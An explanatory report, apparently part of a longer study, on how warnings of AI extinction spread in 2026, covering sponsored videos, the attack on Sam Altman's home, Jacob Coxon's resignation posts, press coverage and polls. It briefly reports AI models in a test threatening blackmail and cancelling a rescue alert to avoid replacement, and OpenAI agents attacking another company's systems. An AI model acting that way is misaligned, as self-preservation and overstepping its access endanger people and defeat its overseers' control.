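The rule limits which subjects the fellows cover, not what they conclude, but the choice of fellows also affects what they say, as it does in donor-funded training for journalists. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the organisers counted more than 260 pieces of content, with an estimated reach of over seven million. That averages about 27,000 per piece, though the same person may be counted several times, and a few hits probably account for much of the total. A second, ten-week course ran from September to November, according to *Meet the Fellows*.

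Mox, which proposed a similar fellowship in 2025, estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. At that rate, the Future of Life Institute's monthly budget would buy 12 million minutes, or ten minutes each from 1.2 million people. That is cheap, but viewing time is evidence only of awareness. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured what people believed after reading headlines, and a similar experiment with these videos would cost little.

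### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz runs *Species*, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper. He said the video went on to get 10 million views.

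The murder in Spartz's title probably comes from a second test in the same research, which Anthropic published in 2025. In that fictional scenario, an executive who plans to replace the AI is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the AI can cancel the emergency alert that would save him. Many of the models cancelled it. Anthropic's researchers warned that this set-up was even more contrived than the blackmail test. Spartz therefore based his title on the least realistic part of the research, and the word "murder" wrongly suggests that someone died. Many people who scrolled past would have seen only the title.

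The new word may not be the only reason the video did better, because YouTube may have started promoting it for other reasons. But creators who see such a result, and sponsors who count views, have a strong reason to do the same again. A viewer who later learns that nobody was in danger may also dismiss the blackmail result, which deserves more attention. Spartz has since moved towards fictional stories about AI taking over the world, because he thinks storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". Clearly labelled fiction would at least be less misleading than a test with an exaggerated title.

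### The "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the super PACs

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, blames public distrust of AI on what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The accusation is that a few rich donors fund the research, campaign groups, journalists and now influencers, so that what looks like widespread concern comes from one small network. Critics add that the resulting rules would favour Anthropic, because Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's main donors, were early investors in the company.

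Much of this is accurate. Donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gave a much larger figure for the effective altruism movement, $5.9 billion in six years, but it included left-of-centre political causes and other spending that need not concern AI. The accusation explains public opinion less well, since people also worry about AI because of their jobs, their children and their electricity bills. Daniel Kokotajlo denied that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he saw a real risk that many people in the movement would be "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

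The technology industry also spends heavily, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president supports, raised $125 million for the 2026 midterms, about 100 times what the Future of Life Institute's creator fund spends in a year. *The New York Times* reported in February that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. Campaigners also have larger allies. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Sacks has since started his own super PAC.

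Humans First shows how hard it can be to tell a grassroots group from a front. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall, where an ally of the Trump strategist Steve Bannon appeared alongside a veteran of the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally that preceded the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release.

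The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced Humans First to a project of the Center for AI Safety and to early money from Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy. Jordan Schachtel of The Dossier accused its backers of presenting an existing plan for regulation as conservative. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, that Humans First was already independent when she joined, and that it had taken no money from him. She said the attempt to unite left and right had failed because the two sides work and talk so differently.

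The history makes suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't prove that anyone controls Kremer. She says stories of chatbots manipulating children brought her to the issue, and Bannon would likely distrust technology companies without a Facebook co-founder's encouragement. A full list of the group's current donors would be better evidence than its origins or her denials.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

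At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's property in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a gate. At about 5 a.m. a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt. Villalobos (2026) gives this account for the FBI in *Criminal Complaint*.

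Moreno-Gama also had a document in three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to run or invest in AI companies. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". In the second part he discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case Altman survived.

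The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports that the man had published six essays between January and March, including "A Eulogy for Man". In that essay he praised a "Warrior" willing to kill for ideas. An account in his name had also posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Altman at first suspected a link to a critical magazine profile of him, but the document suggests the motive was fear of extinction.

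It does not settle why that fear led to violence. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer, Diamond Ward, said Moreno-Gama had advocated peaceful measures and was having a mental health crisis, and his parents said his problems were recent. Rodriguez (2026), in *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst*, quotes the FBI as calling the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". By July, Ward said he had acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A person with psychosis can still plan an attack, so the two descriptions could both be true.

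### Who was responsible

White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who had been angry about *AI 2027*'s date, told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). He presented the attack as the logical outcome of the book's message, according to The Verge. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of "AI panic", also blamed talk of imminent extinction (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said some of the ideas in circulation were not responsible and had consequences.

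The best evidence for this charge is in Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, an otherwise partisan attack on campaigners, their donors and the press. It quotes Stop AI, a protest group, accusing OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone". Unlike a warning that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, that accusation could lead a person who takes it literally to regard violence as self-defence.

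Campaigners condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages in two years on its public Discord chat server, but had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Duffy reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that he had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was yes. Stop AI said it had already removed its co-founders over provocative statements about violence.

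PauseAI argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely because without them, desperate people would act alone. That may be true in general, but this case does not support it well. Moreno-Gama had belonged to PauseAI's forum for about two years and, if the charges are right, still acted alone.

Yudkowsky answered that violence could not work, even for someone with no moral objection to it. If one researcher or executive disappeared, others would carry on, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips. In his view, only a law that applies everywhere could stop superintelligence. He has said that states might have to enforce such a treaty with an airstrike on an illegal data centre, but he distinguishes predictable force under a known law from a private attack. The distinction is sound, and critics who accuse him of calling for people to bomb data centres misstate his proposal.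 But his argument can only deter people who follow it, and someone in a psychotic crisis may not be able to.

Other writers blamed the industry instead. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* noted that Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015 and had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* accused executives of using such warnings to sell their products and then telling everyone else to calm down. Even within OpenAI, the researcher Jason Wolfe objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full.

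Softer language about extinction would not remove all danger of violence. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The police have not confirmed a motive, but the note concerns a local dispute rather than extinction. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that social movements often produce a violent fringe, which can make the moderates look more credible. PauseAI's head, Maxime Fournes, feared that it would discredit them.

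An attack on AI staff counts as panic under the definition used for these campaigns, and Moreno-Gama's own document links this attack to the fear of extinction. It is therefore reasonable to ask campaigners to watch their forums and avoid calling their opponents murderers. Asking them to stop warning of extinction would be much harder to justify if they believe the warning is true. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that recruits people to work on AI risks, said the AI safety community was not to blame but that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

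## The September 2026 warnings in the news

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts of 8 September 2026 drew far more views than any video campaigners had sponsored. Coxon was 27 and almost unknown. He had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Within a week, human extinction from AI was the top story on American evening television, and President Trump had called the fear of it a hoax.

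### From one post to the evening news

Coxon published seven short posts on X on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He reported that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it could wipe out humanity before the decade ended. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

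Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. By 10 September his reply had 37.2 million views, according to the copy Marcus reproduced.

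On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". According to Ball, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god". By the next day Coxon had appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper, and two more researchers had spoken to NBC. Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, said there were "no adults in the room". Joe Benton, who used to lead a safety team at Anthropic, worried that AI might move too fast for people to prepare. Both had joined METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems are dangerous.

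Politicians then responded to the warnings. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report of 11 September, quotes Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, telling Washington to "wake up". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of the House on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who had complained in 2024 about donor-funded AI fellows, pointed on the talk show *The View* to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Senator Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* that anyone who ignored the experts would be a "moron".

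In the second week, coverage focused less on Coxon because the heads of AI companies were now calling for a slowdown themselves. Tim Graham's Fox News column *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) reports that Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* on 14 September with "Doomsday warning!" Her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic*, said people should be "extremely worried" and described the July Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems. On 15 September, David Muir opened ABC's evening news with Trump rejecting the warnings. Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

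Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles or airtime. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) describes a "tidal wave" of coverage but gives no figure. The only numbers concern the posts themselves. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, said on 10 September that 100 million people had seen them. Three days later, paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) put the total at 169 million views. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of people was probably much smaller than either figure.

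### What Coxon knew and what he predicted

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but admitted in private that they were afraid. He could report his colleagues' beliefs at first hand because he had worked with them for about three years. His other claim, that AI might kill everyone by about 2030, was a forecast, and nothing he had heard at work could establish it.

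The evidence for the first claim is good. Hubinger confirmed it while still working at Anthropic. Marcus, who rejects the forecast, thinks Coxon was in a position to testify about his colleagues and says OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

However, Coxon's posts suggest that the belief was common but not universal. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". This fits poorly with his sentence about "the people building AI", which is the only one many viewers would have heard.

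Coxon's and Hubinger's statements also cover different periods. Coxon's colleagues feared extinction by the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, but Hubinger did not say how he would spread it. Attaching his 10% to Coxon's date therefore produces a forecast that neither of them made.

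Some reporters kept these claims separate. The morning after the posts, Stanciuc (2026) warned in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was more specific than the summaries suggested. She noted that he had called safety work at the companies inadequate, not fake, and that Hubinger's number was a personal estimate. But even she overstated one point, writing that everyone involved appeared to believe the risk was real. Reuters quoted Coxon's sentence about what colleagues believe, but opened its report by saying only that two researchers had warned of extinction.

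Other reports were careless:

- Muir attributed the 10% estimate on ABC to a "former AI researcher". Coxon had left the industry, but the estimate was Hubinger's, and Hubinger had not left.
- paddo wrote that Hubinger had put extinction at over 10% "this decade", which changes his deadline.
- Fortune's headline referred to what Coxon saw in three years "at the lab", meaning Anthropic. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI.
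- The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) put words in quotation marks that differ from what Coxon wrote, although the meaning is close.

The mistake on ABC did the most damage because viewers could not tell that the man who said the company had no plan was still a head of research there. His statement is stronger evidence about the company than the same statement from a former employee would be.

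Coxon also mixed observation with prediction. His posts mostly described a state of mind, but on television he discussed the forecast. Marcus paraphrased him as telling Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, and he told Ari Melber of MS NOW that it could be "lights out". Interviewers naturally asked him about the end of the world, but he could have been more careful to say each time what he had seen and what he was guessing.

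### The claim that the warnings were marketing

The most common dismissal was that AI companies gain from sounding dangerous. Bode (2026) argued in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that talk of doom lets technology firms exaggerate what their software can do and prepares the way for laws that protect them from competitors. O'Connell (2026) argued in the *Irish Times* article *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* that such ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment.

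Coxon had anticipated this charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives tended to play down their fears in public. His denial alone proves little, but what he and Hubinger did supports it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a value that some investors put as high as $2 trillion. An employee who wanted to help the sale would hardly accuse the company of gambling with people's lives, nor would a head of research announce that it had no plan for its most dangerous product. Ball, who thinks the extinction story is nonsense, believes both men were sincere.

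Trump's word "hoax" fails for the same reason. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so using the word implies that these people don't believe what they say. When a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI, he answered, "I don't have any." That answer expresses confidence, but it gives no reason to think that Hubinger or Coxon was lying.

A warning can work as advertising even if the people giving it are sincere. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that flashy alarm may help sell AI, since a product able to end civilisation must be very powerful. Marcus makes the same complaint about investors. This argument is harder to refute than a claim about motives, because it concerns only the warning's effect. But it is also a weaker reason to dismiss the warning, which may raise money for Anthropic and still be true.

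Many people, including the Fox columnist, also found it suspicious that companies that said they were so worried didn't slow down on their own. Coxon answered that people at Anthropic believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first despite the risk. Stanciuc called this a trap. The belief explains how people can fear a technology and keep building it, but it is also convenient for anyone with a well-paid job at an AI company. Coxon himself thought it was not a good enough reason, and called entering the race a "hubristic gamble".

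### Whether extinction by 2030 is plausible

Marcus gave the fullest technical reply, two days after the posts. He argued that even if machines are superintelligent, want to take over, and cannot be unplugged, someone still has to explain how that leads to the death of every human being. He said he had never seen anyone who fears extinction explain this step in a sophisticated way, and that they seemed to know nothing about how wars work. He considered Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but found its account of the killing weak.

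Coxon did not explain on television how an AI would kill everyone. He mentioned hacking, persuasion and biological weapons, and asked viewers to imagine a million drones activating all over the world. These could kill a great many people, but killing everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines, is much harder. According to Ball, when CNN asked for a scenario, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model.

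That incident was the strongest evidence he had, and he overstated it. He told Bret Baier of Fox News that he saw very intelligent systems and "hard proof that we don't know how to control them". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, gave a less alarming explanation. She said that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She added that they could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, another sceptic, discussed what such incidents showed, and he also thought that the real risks lay elsewhere.

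Mitchell's explanation is a good reason not to call the incident proof, but it isn't very reassuring. If a leading company could leave a security gap and not notice a model using it, it could do the same with a more capable model. The incident shows that containment depends on people who make mistakes, but not what a superintelligence would want or whether anyone could stop it.

Hubinger's number has a similar weakness, because he published no calculation for it. Ball complained that no journalist seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached it. Hinton called the number "not unreasonable" but added no new evidence.

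The implausibility argument therefore works well against a confident forecast of extinction by 2030, which is weaker without a known route to extinction. It works less well against the general worry, because people often fail to foresee how a cleverer opponent will beat them. In October, Marcus told Fox Business that AI would cost human lives and that the White House was wrong to let companies police themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Someone who read only the title of his September essay, which says that AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030, might have thought he was defending the industry.

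### Distraction and blame

Ball and Bode also revived the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from other harms. Ball wrote that laws are urgently needed to address fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations and deepfakes that subvert elections. He cited Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, who thinks that talk of existential threats can obscure these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Bode's list was more political and included pollution, harm to workers, and the weakening of American regulators under Trump.

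Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent evidence that extinction headlines distract readers, but they did not test the effect on newsrooms. Nobody knows what the top story on 14 September would have been instead of extinction, but a report on algorithmic bias was not the most likely one. The lawmakers in the Reuters report were discussing outside audits and government testing, which could also catch some of the failures that worry Ball.

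Ball had a better argument about blame, which was that focusing on what the software wanted draws attention away from who left it connected to the internet. News outlets widely reported that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as though it were a criminal with a mind of its own. Amodei wrote about AI agents almost as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. An outside report on the incident, commissioned by OpenAI, described agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" carrying out projects. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich remarked that nobody described the corporations in the same way, as the parties in charge with standards to meet.

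This criticism applies to much of the coverage but hardly to Coxon's posts. He blamed OpenAI and Anthropic by name, and objected that a decision this big should not come from "a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system). Journalists could have reported his warning as an accusation against two employers, but many focused on the AI systems instead.

### Attacks on Coxon himself

Bode dismissed Coxon as a 27-year-old who had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months". He also held it against Coxon that he had told Fox News that Trump could make a good deal with China, and had agreed with the president that global warming "doomsday scenarios were overplayed". People on the right attacked Coxon as a Democratic operative. Marcus describes a social media thread that made this accusation without real evidence. Marcus also describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic,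 which may have come from an inaccurate profile written by AI.

Marcus thought it absurd to call Coxon an entry-level employee, since Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Even if Bode's figure of four months is right, it leaves out most of Coxon's career. But his shorter time at Anthropic is a reason for caution about his account of what people there thought. Hubinger's agreement matters more on that point than Coxon's own account.

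His politics matter less, because a person can be wrong about the climate and still report accurately what colleagues said over lunch. He may also have been flattering Trump to win support for an agreement with China, which would be normal for a campaigner. His character hardly matters to the forecast, because the argument for it does not rest on his authority. Ball thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable on such questions, and Marcus sees little reason to believe that AI researchers understand the world beyond their technical field. Both objections apply to every insider, regardless of honesty or seniority.

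Bode also misdescribed the claim, writing that Coxon's main concern was that software had become sentient and escaped human control. The seven posts do not mention sentience, and they describe superhuman systems as coming soon. A reader who knew the warning only from Bode would have rejected a claim Coxon did not make.

### What media critics said

Ball complained mainly that interviewers were unprepared. He thought CNN should have replied, in effect, "so that's it?" when Coxon offered the OpenAI hack as his scenario. He later wrote in *Prospect* that few journalists had examined where the claims came from, because they assumed that people who make a technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender also lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The Fox column said more bluntly that reporters had little idea how serious the threat was, because the experts themselves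 could not agree.

Some programmes did examine the claim. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, an NPR piece from 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) asked whether AI could wipe out humanity and, if so, how. The BBC played clips of Sam Altman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Sanders one after another, then let Marcus rebut all three. Marcus (2026) called the clips nonsense in *Sam Altman says trust me*, but did not blame the BBC for showing them, because the public might reasonably want to know what prominent people were claiming.

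*The Irish Times* returned to the subject several times. *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, by its media columnist (Linehan, 2026), found that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". In December, *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner* (Jennifer O'Connell, 2026) objected that people who give such warnings never seem able to name projects or companies to shut down, or people to punish. Coxon is a partial exception. He named two companies and suggested a temporary ban, but he did not say which projects should stop or who should enforce the ban, so a legislator who wanted to act on his posts would still have had to work out most of the details.

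On the public radio programme *On the Media*, Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* discussed two rival stories about AI, one that exaggerates its power and one that minimises it. WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* describes his concern that both can lead people to misunderstand the technology and what to do about it. That concern applies well to September's coverage. A bulletin that sets Coxon against Trump gives viewers a choice between doom and a hoax, and leaves out Marcus, who rejects the forecast but wants strict regulation.

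American critics also divided by party. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, published on the conservative site NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) wrote that ABC and NBC had echoed hysterical fears and seemed to be campaigning for rules that would favour the big AI companies. He praised CBS for letting viewers decide. From the other side, the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), in *Fox News*, accused the network of defending the AI industry against the experts, after its writer watched 20 hours of Fox in the week to 20 September. Fox also interviewed Coxon. Neither critic compared the networks systematically, and both set out to find bias in outlets they already distrusted.

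The division is a change from 2022–2024, when right-leaning outlets in Allaham and colleagues' sample mentioned extinction slightly more often than left-leaning ones. One likely reason is that Trump took a side. But the Republicans Luna and Cruz did not repeat his claim that there was nothing to worry about.

### Why this warning travelled further

Coxon was less senior than Jan Leike or Hinton, who had also given public warnings, so rank explains very little about how far Coxon's warning spread. Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned with his warning in 2024. Coxon's thread drew 28 times as many views, according to paddo, which would put Leike's at about six million. Hinton was far more eminent than either when he left Google in 2023. Hubinger's position probably helped Coxon's warning more than rank did, because he was still at the company and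 gave broadcasters a number that ABC was still repeating a week later.

The summer's incidents with AI agents are a better explanation. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and cited it when answering CNN, and Tyrangiel cited it when answering NBC. Participants in Engagious's August focus groups had found the incident persuasive, but most had not heard of it before, so the attack had not become widely known on its own. Coxon's resignation gave journalists someone to interview about it. Without the attack, he could have offered them only a prediction, as earlier researchers did.

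The campaigns of the previous three years may have made people more receptive to the warning. Ball notes that nothing in it was new after the books, the summits and Hinton's interviews, and suggests that it may have been the last straw for people already uneasy about AI. Journalists and politicians had heard the argument before, and Congress was already working on bills about catastrophic risk, so Cruz could point to that work. There is no good evidence that a campaign group arranged the posts. Kate Devlin of King's College London told Ball that such claims always get huge coverage because they touch primal fears. That may be part of the reason, but it can't explain why Coxon's warning got so much more attention than Leike's.

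The approaching midterm elections can explain only the later stages. Tens of millions of people had seen the posts before most politicians said anything, and those who shared them were probably not thinking about the elections. The elections did give candidates a reason to respond quickly, but they also competed with the warnings for attention. On 11 September, *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026) introduced a Fox podcast that covered Coxon alongside the Republican midterm convention and Trump's plan to send adults $5,000 cheques.

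Chance probably also played a part. X's software promotes some posts over others, and an early burst of sharing can make one warning famous while a similar one gets little attention. A senior colleague also publicly agreed with Coxon the same night, which a campaigner could not arrange by copying his wording and timing.

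## What polls show before and after September 2026

Tens of millions of people probably saw Jacob Coxon's warning, but people can hear a warning without demanding action. Over the next three weeks, several pollsters asked Americans whether they believed in the danger and what they wanted done about it. The results look inconsistent, mainly because the pollsters asked different questions.

Pollsters can ask how concerned people are about extinction, how likely they think it is, how AI compares with other problems, or which policy they support. Someone who gives extinction only a 2% chance could still be very concerned about it. When YouGov, a polling company, asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, the causes ranked somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern. In that poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44%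 thought the same of AI.

A person's general opinion of AI is also a poor predictor of whether they fear that it will cause human extinction. In the same YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed Americans in February and March of that year, heavy users were less likely than non-users to rate AI negatively (34% compared with 46%).

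### Two questions about human survival

YouGov polled 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Quinnipiac University found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" in a poll published on 30 September 2026 (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because the two questions describe different risks, the 27-point difference does not reliably measure how concern changed over those three and a half years.

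Quinnipiac's question is much easier to say yes to than YouGov's. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival, which may not lead to extinction, and the words "could potentially" cover even a remote chance. YouGov asked about the end of the human race. About 13% of respondents gave no opinion in YouGov's poll, compared with about 2% in Quinnipiac's, and some of YouGov's undecided respondents might have chosen "somewhat concerned" if pressed.

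YouGov has since repeated its question. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned by September 2026. Even the liberals were 12 points below Quinnipiac's average for all Americans, so much of the apparent 27-point rise probably comes from the change in question wording.

Two days after Coxon's posts, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) used another wording, asking people in Britain whether this outcome was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". The question measures belief but not worry, and respondents who put the chance at 5% have to decide whether that counts as realistic.

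### How Americans saw the danger

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune reported in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

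Landymore's title and Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), both overstate the evidence. The 63% combines the three groups who saw at least a moderate risk, and the largest of these groups called the risk moderate. Politico's poll measured how large people thought the risk was, and a person can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it, let alone terrified.

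About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing, though this was the most common reason the press gave for dismissing Coxon. Most people still distrusted the industry's leaders: Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are consistent, because someone can believe that executives are frightened and not trust them to act on it, which was roughly Coxon's own position.

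Quinnipiac also asked people to choose which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible because many people worry about agents but worry more about human misuse. Campaigners who warn about loss of control are therefore describing the danger that fewer people chose, although human misuse could also cause a catastrophe, for example if someone used AI to make a biological weapon.

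### Slowing AI and stopping it

Support for a halt depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute's survey (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proven safe. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls, which offered alternatives, found less support.

| Poll | What people could choose | Support for a halt |
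|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, or continued development for its benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% |

Many people who accept a pause would probably prefer a slowdown if a poll offered it. This explains the lower support for a halt better than a real fall by half, which is unlikely in a year of alarming news about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, which is milder than a permanent ban on superintelligence. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The institute campaigns for a pause, so it has an interest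 in the highest figure, but an opponent who quoted only the 30% would also be misleading, because 77% in total wanted AI companies to go slower or stop.

Support for regulation was broader. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Because the question included a drawback, this result is more informative than the finding that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish "guardrails", a term that does not specify any policy. However, Quinnipiac did not mention competition with China, the drawback that opponents of regulation raise most often.

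The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. The support for human control is encouraging for campaigners, though probably few people would tell a pollster that it is unimportant. Protecting workers had about as much support as a government priority, so the poll gives politicians no reason to put preventing extinction ahead of protecting jobs.

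### AI among the country's other problems

Gallup, another polling company, regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup doesn't offer a list of answers, so people mention only what comes to mind, which makes the question a strict test of salience. It has no separate category for AI, and the closest is "advancement of computers/technology".

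In July 2026, fewer than 0.5% of answers fell into this category, or fewer than about six of the 1,200 people interviewed (Gallup, 2026). The share was 1% in April and, according to an earlier set of Gallup figures, in December 2025. People could name more than one problem, so hardly anyone mentioned technology even as an additional answer. Some people who worry about AI and work may have said "jobs" instead, but only 1% named unemployment or jobs. The government or poor leadership was named by 28%, immigration by 12% and inflation by 11%.

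*AI 2027* forecast 4% for 2027, which is at least eight times the July figure. The AI Futures Project had defended the low forecast by saying that it expected AI's most frightening abilities to remain secret. It also thought the measure was hard to move, since only 1% had named climate change the month before. The secrecy argument looks weaker after September 2026, when television news was discussing AI agents that had attacked another company.

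The measure can move quickly. Fewer than 0.5% named war in the Middle East in February 2026, but 8% did in April and 3% in July. The share naming immigration rose from 10% in January to 20% in February and was back at 11% by April. So AI could pass 4% in 2027 if something happens that people notice in their own lives, such as mass layoffs or a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. A warning about a future event probably affects the measure less than a war does.

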